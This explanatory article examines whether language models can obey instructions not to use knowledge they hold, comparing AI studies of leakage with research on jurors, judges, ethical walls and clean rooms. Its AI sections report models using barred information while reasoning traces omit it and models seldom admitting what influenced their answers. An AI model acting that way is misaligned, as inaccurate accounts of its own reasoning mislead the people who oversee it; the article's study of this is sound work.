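# Can AI systems reliably comply with instructions not to use knowledge they have?

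## What does it mean not to use something you know?

People often instruct AI systems not to use something they know. Most of these systems are language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time by computing how probable each possible next fragment is. Whether such a model can comply depends partly on what counts as complying, and four cases show how much that varies.

A company wants its own version of a program whose code belongs to someone else. Traditionally, it would use a clean room, in which the people who write the new version have had no access to the original's protected material. Instead, the company gives the job to a model that was probably trained on the original code and tells it not to use that code.

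A model working through a mathematics test opens a folder and finds the answer key. Its instructions are to solve the problems itself.

A man tells an assistant about his illness. Later in the same conversation, he asks it to help with a job application without taking the illness into account.

Researchers who want to know how well a model forecasts can ask it about events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes years. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to forecast the 2024 US presidential election, with the instruction to use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023.

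Telling an AI system not to use something it knows is similar to a judge telling jurors to disregard testimony. In both cases, the barred information is the knowledge that the person or system is told not to use.

### Weights and context

Information that a model has been told not to use can be in two places. One is the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and store what the model learned. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. The forecasting researcher imposes a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if the training cutoff were earlier than it is.

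A model's other source of knowledge is its context, the text it receives while it works, including instructions, documents and the results of any tools it runs. Many models also work through the problem in writing before they answer, and they read this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, as they continue.

The original program's code and the election result are in the weights, while the illness is in the context. Test answers can be in either, and researchers call both cases contamination.

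The difference between knowledge in the context and knowledge in the weights matters because people can edit a context by deleting a line and running the model again. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters who could not hear or understand certain remarks, and found that the leaks stopped when the models received only what the character could perceive. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one piece of information in a model's weights, the way one deletes a row from a database. Training a new model on data without the offending material is possible but very expensive. So an instruction not to use something in the context often replaces a deletion that someone could have made, while an instruction not to use something in the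 weights may be the only affordable option.

### Not stating, not relying, not being influenced

"Don't use it" can mean at least three things, each harder to satisfy than the one before.

The weakest requirement is that the model not state the barred information. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize this for cutoff dates set in a prompt. They break a response into separate factual claims and require that none of them became verifiable only after the cutoff. A description of Twitter as of May 2015 fails if it mentions Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company, but passes if it describes only a 140-character service run by Dick Costolo, regardless of what happened inside the model.

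A stricter demand is not to rely on the information deliberately. The test-taker must not look up answer 7 in the key and then write a derivation that arrives there. A model's reasoning trace is the natural place to check for this, but a trace that never mentions the information is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Li and colleagues audited the traces of models trained specifically to reason, and 98.8% contained no reference to anything after the cutoff date given in the prompt. Yet the same models forecast much better on questions whose outcomes were in their training data than on those whose outcomes were not. Asking the model is no more reliable. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told eleven leading models to say which supplied information their answers depended on. When a user's suggestion had in fact changed the answer, nine of the eleven acknowledged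 it in only 1–31% of cases.

The strictest requirement is that the information have no influence at all. Holtzman and West (2026) show in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a model can fail to meet this requirement without ever stating the information. They gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that matched a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. No story contained its secret word, but the second models picked correctly in up to 79% of trials because the stories included related details, such as a slender stringed instrument and a bow when the secret was "violin".

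These results require a distinction between disclosure and use. Disclosure is stating the barred information, and use is letting it change the output, whether or not the output states it. The absence of disclosure is weak evidence about use, and sometimes no evidence at all. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes a probe that planted random strings and absurd claims in a private block of text. The downstream model repeated them 0% of the time, whether or not it could see the block.

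### The non-use standard

The strictest demand has a compact statement, which can be called the non-use standard: the output should be what it would have been had the system never had the barred information. Models choose among probable continuations partly at random, so the same prompt yields different outputs on different runs, and the comparison has to be between distributions of outputs. Writing *k* for the barred information,

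$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{task},\ k,\ \text{instruction not to use } k) \;=\; P(\text{output} \mid \text{task},\ \text{no } k)$$

Leakage can be defined by comparing two systems. The first has a piece of knowledge, *k*, in its weights or its context and has been instructed not to use it. The second has *k* in neither place. Leakage is any measurable effect of *k* that makes the first system behave differently from the second.

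Computer security has had a similar formula for more than forty years. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference between groups of users who share a machine. Group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, after any sequence of commands, *u* sees exactly the same output as if *G*'s commands had been removed from the sequence. Like the non-use standard, this definition compares outcomes with and without the secret. It does not depend on whether the secret appears explicitly on *u*'s screen.

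The analogy is imperfect. Goguen and Meseguer described machines whose outputs are fully determined by their inputs, so they could require identical outputs and seek a mathematical proof. With a language model, comparing outputs requires statistical tests. Their definition also assumes, as Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference* state explicitly, that the machine's initial state contains nothing sensitive and that secrets arrive only through commands. The man's illness fits this assumption because it entered through the context, but the election result does not, because it was already in the model's weights.

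Suppose a central bank cut its interest rate in a certain month, and a capable forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given a cut a 40% chance. A model that learned of the cut in training is prompted to use only information from before the decision. It discusses inflation and past decisions without mentioning the outcome, and estimates the chance at 55%. The model hasn't disclosed the outcome, but by this standard it has leaked 15 percentage points, the difference between the two estimates.

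Now suppose the model answers 10%. An ignorant forecaster would not have said 10% either, though moving away from the truth may look like conscientious compliance. This is overcorrection, in which the model steers so far from the barred information that the information still affects its answer. Forecasting researchers often score such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The event happened, so the outcome counts as 1, and the ignorant forecaster scores 0.36, the leaking model about 0.20 and the overcorrecting model 0.81. Leakage therefore makes the model look more skilled than it is, while overcorrection makes it look less skilled.

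If the bank had left its rate unchanged, 10% would instead be the leak and 55% the overcorrection. Matching the ignorant forecaster's average is also not enough. If that forecaster gives 40% every time, a model that gives 70% on half its runs and 10% on the other half still fails, even though it averages 40%.

Research has found that people can overcorrect for bias. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed experiments that warned people about a biasing influence. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), they report that the warning sometimes removed the bias, sometimes reduced it too little, sometimes pushed people past neutral, and sometimes did nothing. *Overcorrection* (2004), a law journal article, describes a study of two job candidates with two positive letters each. One also had a negative letter that later proved irrelevant. Participants rated the candidate with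 the negative letter higher, though the valid evidence was the same for both.

Models do something similar. When Holtzman and West told the models writing the stories to avoid any theme or image associated with the secret, a model whose secret was "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car. For six of the seven models, readers now picked the wrong story significantly more often than chance. With GPT-5.4 they were right only 8.8% of the time, so reversing every guess would have given the right answer in about 91% of trials.

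### Which ignorant system?

The right-hand side of the formula refers to a system that usually does not exist. This is a small problem when the information is in the context, because researchers can create that system by deleting the information. Zhou and colleagues remove the user's suggestion, ask the question four more times and see how often the suggested answer comes back. Zhang instead pairs each scene with a second version that hides a different fact. If the reply changes to match the hidden fact, the system must be using it.

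For information in a model's weights, the obvious standard is how a model retrained without the data would behave. Research on unlearning, which tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned something, commonly takes this as its target. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) gives the classical form, in which the altered model should be as close as possible to one trained only on the remaining data. But hardly anyone can afford to retrain a model at today's scale, and *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that the retrained model is often unknown or impossible to audit. It is also unclear which data to leave out. Removing every report of the 2024 election would not keep a model from learning who won, because later articles on almost any topic in American politics reveal the winner, and removing those too would leave the model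 ignorant of much else.

Li and colleagues worked with two substitutes. The first compares the same model's performance on events from before its training cutoff (simulated ignorance) and after it (true ignorance). Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. The second substitute compares different models on the same questions. On questions that resolved in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204. The two models differ in more than their cutoffs, but they performed about equally well on questions that were new to both. Neither substitute is the system in the formula, and they are persuasive mainly because their results agree despite their different weaknesses.

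The wording of the instruction can also cause problems. "Use nothing from after 2022" can be given both to a system that knows the merger collapsed and to one that doesn't. But "Ignore the fact that the merger collapsed" would reveal the collapse to the second system, so it can't be given to both.

### When permitted facts lead to the barred one

Sometimes permitted and barred information lead to different answers. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model that is told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018, then asked the year of the Tokyo Olympics. In 2018, the Games were scheduled for 2020. The pandemic later delayed them to 2021, so an answer of 2021 is a good sign of leakage.

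Permitted information and a barred fact often lead to the same answer. A strong student who has seen the answer key would get most of the problems right without it. Goguen and Meseguer stated that their approach did not cover the general problem of people inferring unauthorized information from authorized information. The non-use standard allows a system to reach the barred fact as often as a system that didn't know it would, so agreeing with the fact is not in itself a violation. Zhou and colleagues build this into their definition, which counts a suggestion as influential only if the model gives the suggested answer with it and rarely gives that answer without it. Ding and colleagues' measure for single predictions is cruder, because it counts any answer that matches the later outcome as leakage and so penalizes a forecaster who reasoned well or got lucky.

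This answer will not satisfy everyone. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him. That model would fully meet the non-use standard, but a rights holder who objects to the resemblance wants a restriction on what the model produces rather than on what it uses.

### When less will do

Many purposes don't require the full standard. For a description of Twitter as it stood in 2015, leaving out later facts is probably enough, even if they slightly affect the emphasis. Someone guarding a secret may even welcome overcorrection. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid all associations, the number of trials in which a reader could name the exact word fell from 45 to 2 out of 210. Other people want an assistant to use a fact without mentioning it. A host who asks an assistant not to mention a guest's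 nut allergy in the invitation still expects a menu without nuts.

The forecasting test is at the other extreme. The researcher wants to measure accuracy, and a leak that raises accuracy spoils the measurement even if it isn't visible in the text. Some tolerance is still necessary because no finite number of runs can show that two distributions are identical, but the amount allowed affects which influences are detected. By Zhou and colleagues' rule, a suggestion has no influence if the model gives the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it, so the rule would miss a suggestion that raised the frequency of that answer from three runs in four to every run.

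### Unable, or not trying?

A model that fails the standard may be unable to separate the information it was told not to use from everything else, or it may be able to but not do so. One can define the second case, "not trying", by behavior rather than motive. A model was not trying if a different prompt or more reasoning gets it to comply while the information stays where it is.

By that test, some failures are not due to inability. In Zhang's scenes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used speech its character could not understand at a rate 26 percentage points above the guessing baseline. With high reasoning effort, that fell to 3 points, and the model still reported everything the character was allowed to know. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 96 points when only the layout of the scene data changed, so it could comply, but whether it did depended on the format. Something similar holds for knowledge in the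 weights. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* reports that on questions like the Olympics one, where the barred event matters only as a cause, two models without a reasoning trace switched to the earlier answer 13–20% of the time, while two reasoning models did so 48–72% of the time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts built around recall improved compliance, with the largest gains on the same kind of question.

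Li and colleagues found the reverse for forecasts. With a prompted cutoff, the gap between simulated and true ignorance was wider for reasoning models (0.086 in Brier score) than for the others (0.064). Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A model can replace the barred fact about the Games by working out from the published schedule that they were due in 2020. It can't work out in the same way what probability an ignorant forecaster would have assigned to an election result, so it has to estimate what it would have believed without the knowledge it has.

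A single success under fair conditions proves that a model can comply under those conditions, but a hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because the next prompt might have worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the stories for Holtzman and West, the reader matched word to story correctly in 78% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, whether or not they had told the model to keep the word secret. The model may have been unable to keep the word secret, or it may have been able to but the instruction was ineffective. Better prompts and training can help a model that is able to comply, but one that is unable will comply only if someone keeps the information from it.

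## Can jurors and judges disregard what they have heard?

Courts face the same choice between telling people to ignore information and keeping it from them. Psychologists have been testing instructions to ignore information on mock jurors since the 1950s, and more recently on sitting judges.

American judges give two kinds of instruction about evidence, as Sklansky (2013) explains in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*. An instruction to disregard tells jurors to ignore something they have seen or heard, such as a witness's remark about the defendant's criminal record. A limiting instruction lets jurors use evidence for one purpose but not another. For example, they may consider an old conviction when deciding whether to believe the defendant's testimony, but not as a sign that he committed this crime. The law bars some evidence because it is likely to mislead. It also bars some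 accurate evidence because another goal matters more, such as letting clients speak freely to their lawyers.

Courts presume that jurors follow these instructions, though many judges doubt it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practicing lawyers knew the idea to be "unmitigated fiction". In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the Supreme Court defended the presumption as a practical accommodation between the interests of the state and the defendant. Without it, a judge would have to restart a trial with a new jury whenever jurors heard seriously damaging evidence that they should not have heard.

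The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In 1964, it decided that an instruction could not undo the harm from an involuntary confession. Another exception concerns two defendants who are tried together, one of whom has confessed to the police and named the other but doesn't testify. The confession is evidence only against the person who made it. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Court refused to trust jurors to use it against that defendant and ignore it when judging the other. In *Cruz v. New York* (1987), it applied the same rule even though the second defendant had confessed too. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, complain that the Court never explained why jurors would find other damaging evidence, such as a prior conviction, easier to ignore.

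### Experiments with mock jurors

Testing jurors against the non-use standard requires three groups. The first never hears a particular piece of evidence, the second hears it and may use it, and the third hears it but is told to disregard it. The difference between the first two groups' decisions shows how much the evidence matters. If the instruction works perfectly, the third group's decisions will match the first group's, and if it has no effect, they will match the second group's.

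One of the earliest experiments, part of the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s, suggested that telling jurors to disregard information can increase its influence. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes the experiment, in which thirty mock juries listened to a recorded trial about a car accident. Juries awarded the injured passenger an average of $33,000 when they heard that the defendant had no insurance, and $37,000 when they heard that the defendant was insured. When a lawyer objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told jurors to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. However, thirty juries is a small sample for something as variable as damages, and the first group is not a true baseline, because its jurors were told there was no insurance instead of hearing nothing about it.

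Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers got a different result in 1997. They had students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbor. The evidence was weak, and 24% voted to convict. When the case also included a wiretapped call in which the man incriminated himself, 79% did. When the judge excluded the call because the police had recorded it without a warrant, 55% voted to convict, so the instruction removed a little under half of the call's effect. When the judge instead excluded it because the recording was too unclear, 24% voted to convict, the same as without the call.

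The jurors appeared to comply perfectly, but if they believed the judge, they had no reason to use the call anyway, since nobody could be sure what the man had said. The warrant version is a harder test because the call was still believable. It is also closer to what people ask of AI systems, which is usually to set aside true and useful knowledge.

The fullest summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, which pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Evidence that a judge had told jurors to ignore still shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, an effect that Steblay and colleagues describe as small but robust. For evidence against the defendant, the effect was larger when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was illegally obtained,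 and smaller when the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. Evidence had extra influence when a lawyer objected to it and the judge then admitted it.

The effect of giving a reason is less certain than this suggests. Studies in which the judge gave a good reason may have differed from the rest in other ways, and individual experiments conflict. In a 1995 experiment, mock jurors ignored a prior conviction only when the judge gave no explanation for the ruling.

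### Adding to the instruction

Sandberg and colleagues looked for ways to make the instruction work better. Their participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defense. They also learned that he had an old conviction, which the judge told them to disregard.

The first study had 322 participants and tested four additions to the judge's instruction, in all sixteen possible combinations:

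- The defense lawyer asked why the prosecution would bring up an old conviction at all, and suggested that its case was weak.
- The judge explained that the law treats old convictions as less relevant than recent ones.
- Participants promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- Participants gave advice on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

The analysis tested fifteen statistical terms, covering each addition alone and every combination, and only the term for all four together was significant (p = 0.03, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur 3% of the time by chance alone). Participants voted not guilty 48% of the time with none of the additions and 60% of the time with all four. This is weak evidence, because the analysis did not correct for the number of terms tested. Even if none of the additions had any effect, there would be about a 54%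 chance that at least one term would pass the usual 5% threshold.

The second study assigned 624 new participants to four versions of the same trial.

| What participants read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the old conviction | 43.5% |
| The old conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The old conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The old conviction, the instruction and all four additions | 37.2% |

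The standard instruction made no significant difference (p = 0.76). The full package did significantly better than the instruction alone only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. The difference was not significant on the more common two-tailed test (p = 0.098), and a comparison of all four groups at once showed no significant differences.

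The bigger problem is that the inadmissible evidence had no significant effect. People who read about the old conviction without any objection convicted at almost the same rate as people who never read about it. The instruction and the package therefore had no measurable influence to remove, so the study provides little evidence about whether jurors can disregard evidence that does sway them.

The group with the full package also convicted less often than the group that knew nothing of the conviction. If that difference is real, the package pushed people toward acquittal rather than restoring their ignorance, perhaps because it included a lawyer calling the prosecution's case weak. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) found a similar pattern with a detailed warning that eyewitnesses can be wrong. Among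 335 mock jurors, the warning cut convictions from 23% to 9% when the identification was weak, and from 26% to 12% when it was strong. The jurors became more skeptical without getting better at telling good evidence from bad. A lower conviction rate after an instruction therefore does not by itself show that jurors have set aside a particular influence.

### Judges

One might expect judges to do better than jurors, because they have legal training and experience and understand why the rules exist. When a judge decides a case without a jury, appeal courts presume that he or she ignored any inadmissible evidence.

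Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five judicial conferences. Each judge decided several short written cases, and some received versions containing information they were not legally allowed to use. The settlement cases included a reminder of this rule. In the other three cases below, the judges ruled on admissibility themselves, and the last column includes only judges who ruled the information inadmissible.

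| Barred information | Decision | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff asked for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff asked for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| What a plaintiff had told his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
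| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |

The effect of the fraud conviction was only marginally significant, but the other effects were clear. The comparison left out judges who admitted the evidence, which could have distorted it, but including them changes the results little. With them included, 28% ruled for the plaintiff in the lawyer case and 17% convicted in the rape case.

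In the lawyer case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. On the recording, he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for one. A judge who followed the rule completely would have had to ignore that admission, and so might have ruled for a man whose claim the judge knew to be false. Some judges wrote that they would withdraw from the case, including one who added a box labeled "recuse self" to the answer sheet and checked it.

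Judges were also influenced by information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. But they managed to ignore the result of a police search when deciding whether the police had sufficient grounds for it, and they managed to ignore a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer. According to a blog post on the study, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 17.7% of judges convicted without the confession and 20.7% with it, which was not a significant difference.

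Wistrich and colleagues point out that both cases directly involve constitutional rights. Judges may take those rules more seriously or have more practice applying them, though the experiments did not test either explanation. Only the 105 Arizona judges received the confession case, and they were split between two versions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the contrast with the other cases suggests that judges' ability to disregard information depends on what it is and why the law bars it.

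### Why disregarding fails

Daniel Wegner's explanation is that trying to suppress a thought helps to keep it in mind, because people have to remember what they are avoiding in order to check that they aren't thinking about it. He calls this an ironic process. When he and his colleagues told students not to think of a white bear, the students thought of one more than once a minute. They also thought of it more in a later session, when they no longer had to suppress it. According to the theory, the effect is worse when people have a lot on their minds, as jurors do in a complicated trial. But jurors have to control a decision rather than a thought. Sklansky stresses this difference, arguing that people can't forget on command but may be able to leave a fact they remember out of their reasoning.

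Reactance is the urge to resist when someone restricts one's freedom. In one experiment, people who supported a position largely reversed themselves after hearing that they had "no choice" but to agree with it. Jurors who resent being told what to consider might likewise give forbidden evidence more weight. This would explain the Chicago result and a 1977 study in which mock jurors ignored inadmissible police testimony only if the judge had not admonished them to. Other evidence fits less well. The objection in the 1977 study made little sense, and in a 2008 experiment an elaborate instruction worked while a minimal one did not. Reactance is also a poor explanation for judges who had excluded the information themselves.

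Other explanations concern how learning a fact changes a person's judgment. People interpret the rest of the evidence in light of the fact, and ignoring it later does not restore their earlier interpretation. A well-known example is hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that, compared with people who did not know how an event had turned out, people who knew thought the actual outcome had been more likely. The bias persisted when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they were largely unaware of it. Li and colleagues made a similar request of forecasting models. However, the judges who assessed a police search resisted this bias, which should have made the grounds for the search look stronger once they knew what it had found.

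A related difficulty is reproducing the judgment of someone who knows less, which Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named the curse of knowledge in 1989. In their experiments, people who knew companies' actual earnings tried to predict the estimates of people who did not, and their predictions were biased toward the actual earnings. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half. Ignoring the knowledge was in the participants' own interest, so the remaining bias is hard to explain as unwillingness.

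People may also forget where they learned something, which makes that information difficult to set aside. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory and decision-making* (2024), Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues had 339 people read a trial transcript and then a jury discussion that contained false statements about the trial. Some participants later remembered the false statements as evidence from the trial. A judge's warning before the discussion did not change participants' memories or decisions.

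Finally, jurors may believe true evidence should count. Someone who has heard a convincing confession may think it wrong to acquit a murderer because the police lacked a warrant. In a 1981 experiment, mock jurors followed an instruction to disregard evidence against the defendant but did not follow one to disregard evidence in the defendant's favor. If they had been unable to put evidence aside, they would probably have failed to follow either instruction.

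An experiment outside the courtroom separates unwillingness from inability more clearly. Participants rated how nice a teaching assistant was from one to ten. The average rating was 9.33 among those who had heard nothing bad about her and 6.58 among those who had heard an unflattering story. When the storyteller added that she probably shouldn't have mentioned it, the rating was 6.71, almost no improvement. When she said she had been thinking of someone else, it rose to 8.09. Participants could discount most of the story's effect when they had a good reason to, which means that much of the earlier failure was not due to inability. But the story still lowered ratings by more than a point even when participants knew it was about someone else.

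### The case that instructions partly work

Sklansky thinks lawyers and psychologists have given up on instructions too easily. He lists 33 experiments with mock jurors, in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. He argues that the way researchers designed and reported these experiments made instructions look less effective than they are.

Some experiments compared jurors who received an instruction only with jurors who had never heard the evidence. This tests whether the instruction works perfectly, not whether it helps. Sklansky compares it to testing a drug by giving it to sick people and comparing them with people who were never ill. Other researchers treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that the instruction did nothing, though their samples may have been too small to detect one. (The same caution applies to the judges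 who seemed to ignore the confession.)

Some of the instructions were also too weak to test whether jurors could disregard what they had heard. In one experiment, the judge told jurors to use a previous conviction only to help identify who had robbed a bank. That allowed them to infer that someone who had committed one crime had probably committed another, which is the inference the rule was meant to prevent.

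Expectations may have affected the reporting too. A 1973 study at the London School of Economics found that an instruction completely removed the effect of a prior conviction in both of its test cases. Later authors wrote that the instruction had only a slight effect, worked in only one case, or had no effect.

Most experiments also leave out deliberation. Jurors who have to explain their reasoning to each other may find it harder to rely on forbidden evidence, and researchers who observed mock juries saw members remind each other to set it aside. Sklansky says there is no evidence that deliberation makes jurors less likely to follow instructions to disregard evidence, but Wistrich and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which deliberation increased the effect of inadmissible evidence. On balance, the evidence suggests that deliberation helps jurors follow these instructions, but it is less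 uniform than Sklansky implies.

In a 1994 experiment, an instruction changed deliberating jurors' verdicts but not their personal beliefs about the case. Whether this counts as success depends on the instruction's purpose. Under the non-use standard, jurors who privately believe a defendant is guilty comply if they acquit whenever a jury that never heard the barred evidence would have. Jurors can also overcorrect. Wistrich and colleagues cite experiments in which jurors told to disregard evidence favored the party who had requested the instruction more than jurors who never heard the evidence did.

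The research supports Sklansky's view that instructions often reduce the influence of evidence without eliminating it. If a court excludes evidence to discourage illegal searches, making that evidence much less useful to the police may be enough. But the remaining influence is a greater concern for a defendant whose verdict depends on it.

Judges can exclude most inadmissible evidence before jurors hear it, so courts don't rely on instructions to disregard it. But judges who make these rulings have to see the evidence themselves. Wistrich and colleagues therefore recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks not decide the same case, much as law firms use ethical walls to separate lawyers from certain cases.

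## How do ethical walls, clean rooms and immunity law keep knowledge apart?

Ethical walls, clean rooms and blinded experiments give the work to people who never had the barred information, so that nobody has to disregard what they know. They restrict access to the information and rely on records of who had it and when. In a dispute, the party that had the information often has to show that the information did not affect the work, and American immunity law makes this burden especially strict.

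### Ethical walls

Suppose a lawyer has been defending a drug company against a lawsuit, then joins the firm that represents the people suing it. She knows the weak points in the company's defense and must keep them confidential. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023), a model that states adapt for their own rules, her conflict of interest normally extends to every lawyer at the new firm, which would have to drop the case. The rule makes an exception if the firm screens her from the case, which works roughly as follows:

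1. As soon as it learns of the conflict, the firm excludes her from the case and from any share of the fee.
2. She promises in writing not to discuss the case with colleagues or look at its files. The firm tells all other staff not to discuss it with her, and reminds everyone periodically.
3. The firm keeps the files separate and blocks her access to them, including electronic copies. Its document system can log any attempt to open them.
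4. The firm promptly sends her former client a written notice that describes the screen, states that she and the firm are following the rules, and promises to answer questions and objections.
5. She and a partner certify that they have complied, at reasonable intervals if the former client asks, and again when the screen ends.

*Rule 1.10* requires the notice and the certificates. The Colorado Supreme Court's comments on screening suggest the written promise. Those comments and the State Bar of California's *New Rule of Professional Conduct 1.0.1* both include the reminders and blocked files. Requirements vary with the type of conflict. Downey Law Group (2011) counted up to six elements in the model rules, only three of which apply to every screen.

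The screened lawyer stays off the case, so she never has to work on it while ignoring what she knows. But the screen depends on people keeping a promise not to talk, and the people who certify it have an interest in the outcome, so courts don't always accept it. The *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* state that a court may consider other factors when deciding whether to disqualify lawyers, even if they have set up a screen.

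English law puts the burden of proof on the firm. In 1998, the House of Lords stopped the accounting firm KPMG from working on an investigation for Brunei's state investment agency, because KPMG had earlier helped the agency's former chairman, Prince Jefri Bolkiah, with a lawsuit. KPMG had set up a wall specifically for the investigation, but the judges were not satisfied that it would stop information from passing between people who were used to working together. They said that an effective wall normally has to be an established part of the organization.

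Banks need ethical walls because one department may advise on a secret merger while another trades the companies' shares. The departments usually have separate offices and computer systems, and compliance staff approve and record any contact about a deal. Since 1988, American law has required securities brokers to maintain and enforce written procedures against the misuse of inside information.

American regulators largely stopped trying to prove that individual traders used inside information. Courts had disagreed about whether insider trading requires proof that a trader used the information or only that he had it. In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule under which awareness of the information is enough. A trader can't defend himself by saying he would have bought the shares anyway, unless he had committed to the purchase before learning the information. A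 bank has a defense if the employee who decided on the trade didn't know the information and the bank had reasonable procedures to prevent illegal trades.

Ethical walls in banks have a history of failure. In 1966, Merrill Lynch was preparing to sell bonds for Douglas Aircraft when it learned that the company's profits were falling sharply. According to the SEC, it told some of its institutional clients, who sold their shares before the news was public. Merrill Lynch agreed to new internal barriers in a 1968 settlement. In 2012, Goldman Sachs paid $22 million to settle charges about weekly meetings in which its analysts could tip off traders about upcoming ratings changes. Regulators charged it with having inadequate procedures, so they did not have to prove that anyone had traded on a tip. Nobody knows how often walls fail, because casual conversations between employees aren't recorded.

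### Clean rooms

Copyright protects the code of a program but not its function, so a competitor may write a different program that does the same thing. A clean room helps it show that it did so without copying. (It doesn't help against a patent, which a company can infringe even if it invented the same thing independently.)

The best-known example is the BIOS of IBM's personal computer, a small program that starts the machine and connects other software to the hardware. Companies needed an equivalent to sell compatible computers, and IBM sued several of them for copying its code. Phoenix Technologies had one team study IBM's BIOS, which was about eight kilobytes, and describe everything it did without quoting any of the code. Programmers who had never seen IBM's code then wrote a new BIOS from the description. When Phoenix was licensing its BIOS to other companies in 1984, it emphasized that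 its programmer had previously worked with a different company's chips and had no experience even with the Intel processors IBM used.

A lawyer usually checks the description, called a specification, before the second team sees it. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft guide by trade secret lawyers, calls the first team the dirty team and the second the clean team. It suggests placing a monitor, who may be a lawyer, between them. If the monitor finds protected information in the specification, the dirty team has to revise it until none is left. The clean team's questions and the dirty team's answers can also go through the monitor.

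The guide recommends that a written protocol list everyone involved and the dates they joined and left. Members of the clean team may have to fill in questionnaires about their previous work, and both teams may have to sign assurances. The company can also require the dirty team to link every item in the specification to public information or to the company's own documented knowledge.

The specification is the weak point because its writers know the original. A monitor from inside the company is more likely than an outsider to recognize protected information but may be biased. The guide also describes cheaper alternatives, including telling employees not to use another company's information. It says that AI tools could help in a clean room, provided they were not trained on the protected information.

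In a lawsuit between Intel and the Japanese company NEC, Intel claimed that NEC had copied its microcode, the instructions inside a processor that control how it carries out commands. NEC hadn't used a strict clean room to develop its chips, but it set one up as an experiment for the trial, hiring an engineer to write microcode for the same hardware without access to either company's version. Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Intel also pointed to similar errors in its microcode and NEC's, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Similar errors are a good sign of copying, because the demands of the hardware can explain similar solutions but not usually similar mistakes.

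Judge William Gray ruled in 1989 that microcode can be copyrighted but that Intel had not proved infringement, as Tech Monitor reported. He also found that Intel had forfeited its copyright because many of the chips had no copyright notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. He accepted the engineer's code as evidence that some similarities came from the hardware, so the engineer served the same purpose as the ignorant system in the non-use standard.

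Atari Games shows what can happen when protected material reaches a developer. Nintendo's console ran only cartridges that contained its lockout program, and Atari wanted to make its own cartridges. It monitored the signals between the chips and peeled the chips to read the code under a microscope, but neither method worked. In 1988, its lawyer obtained the source code from the U.S. Copyright Office by falsely claiming that Atari needed it to defend itself in a lawsuit. Atari then wrote a program that could unlock the console.

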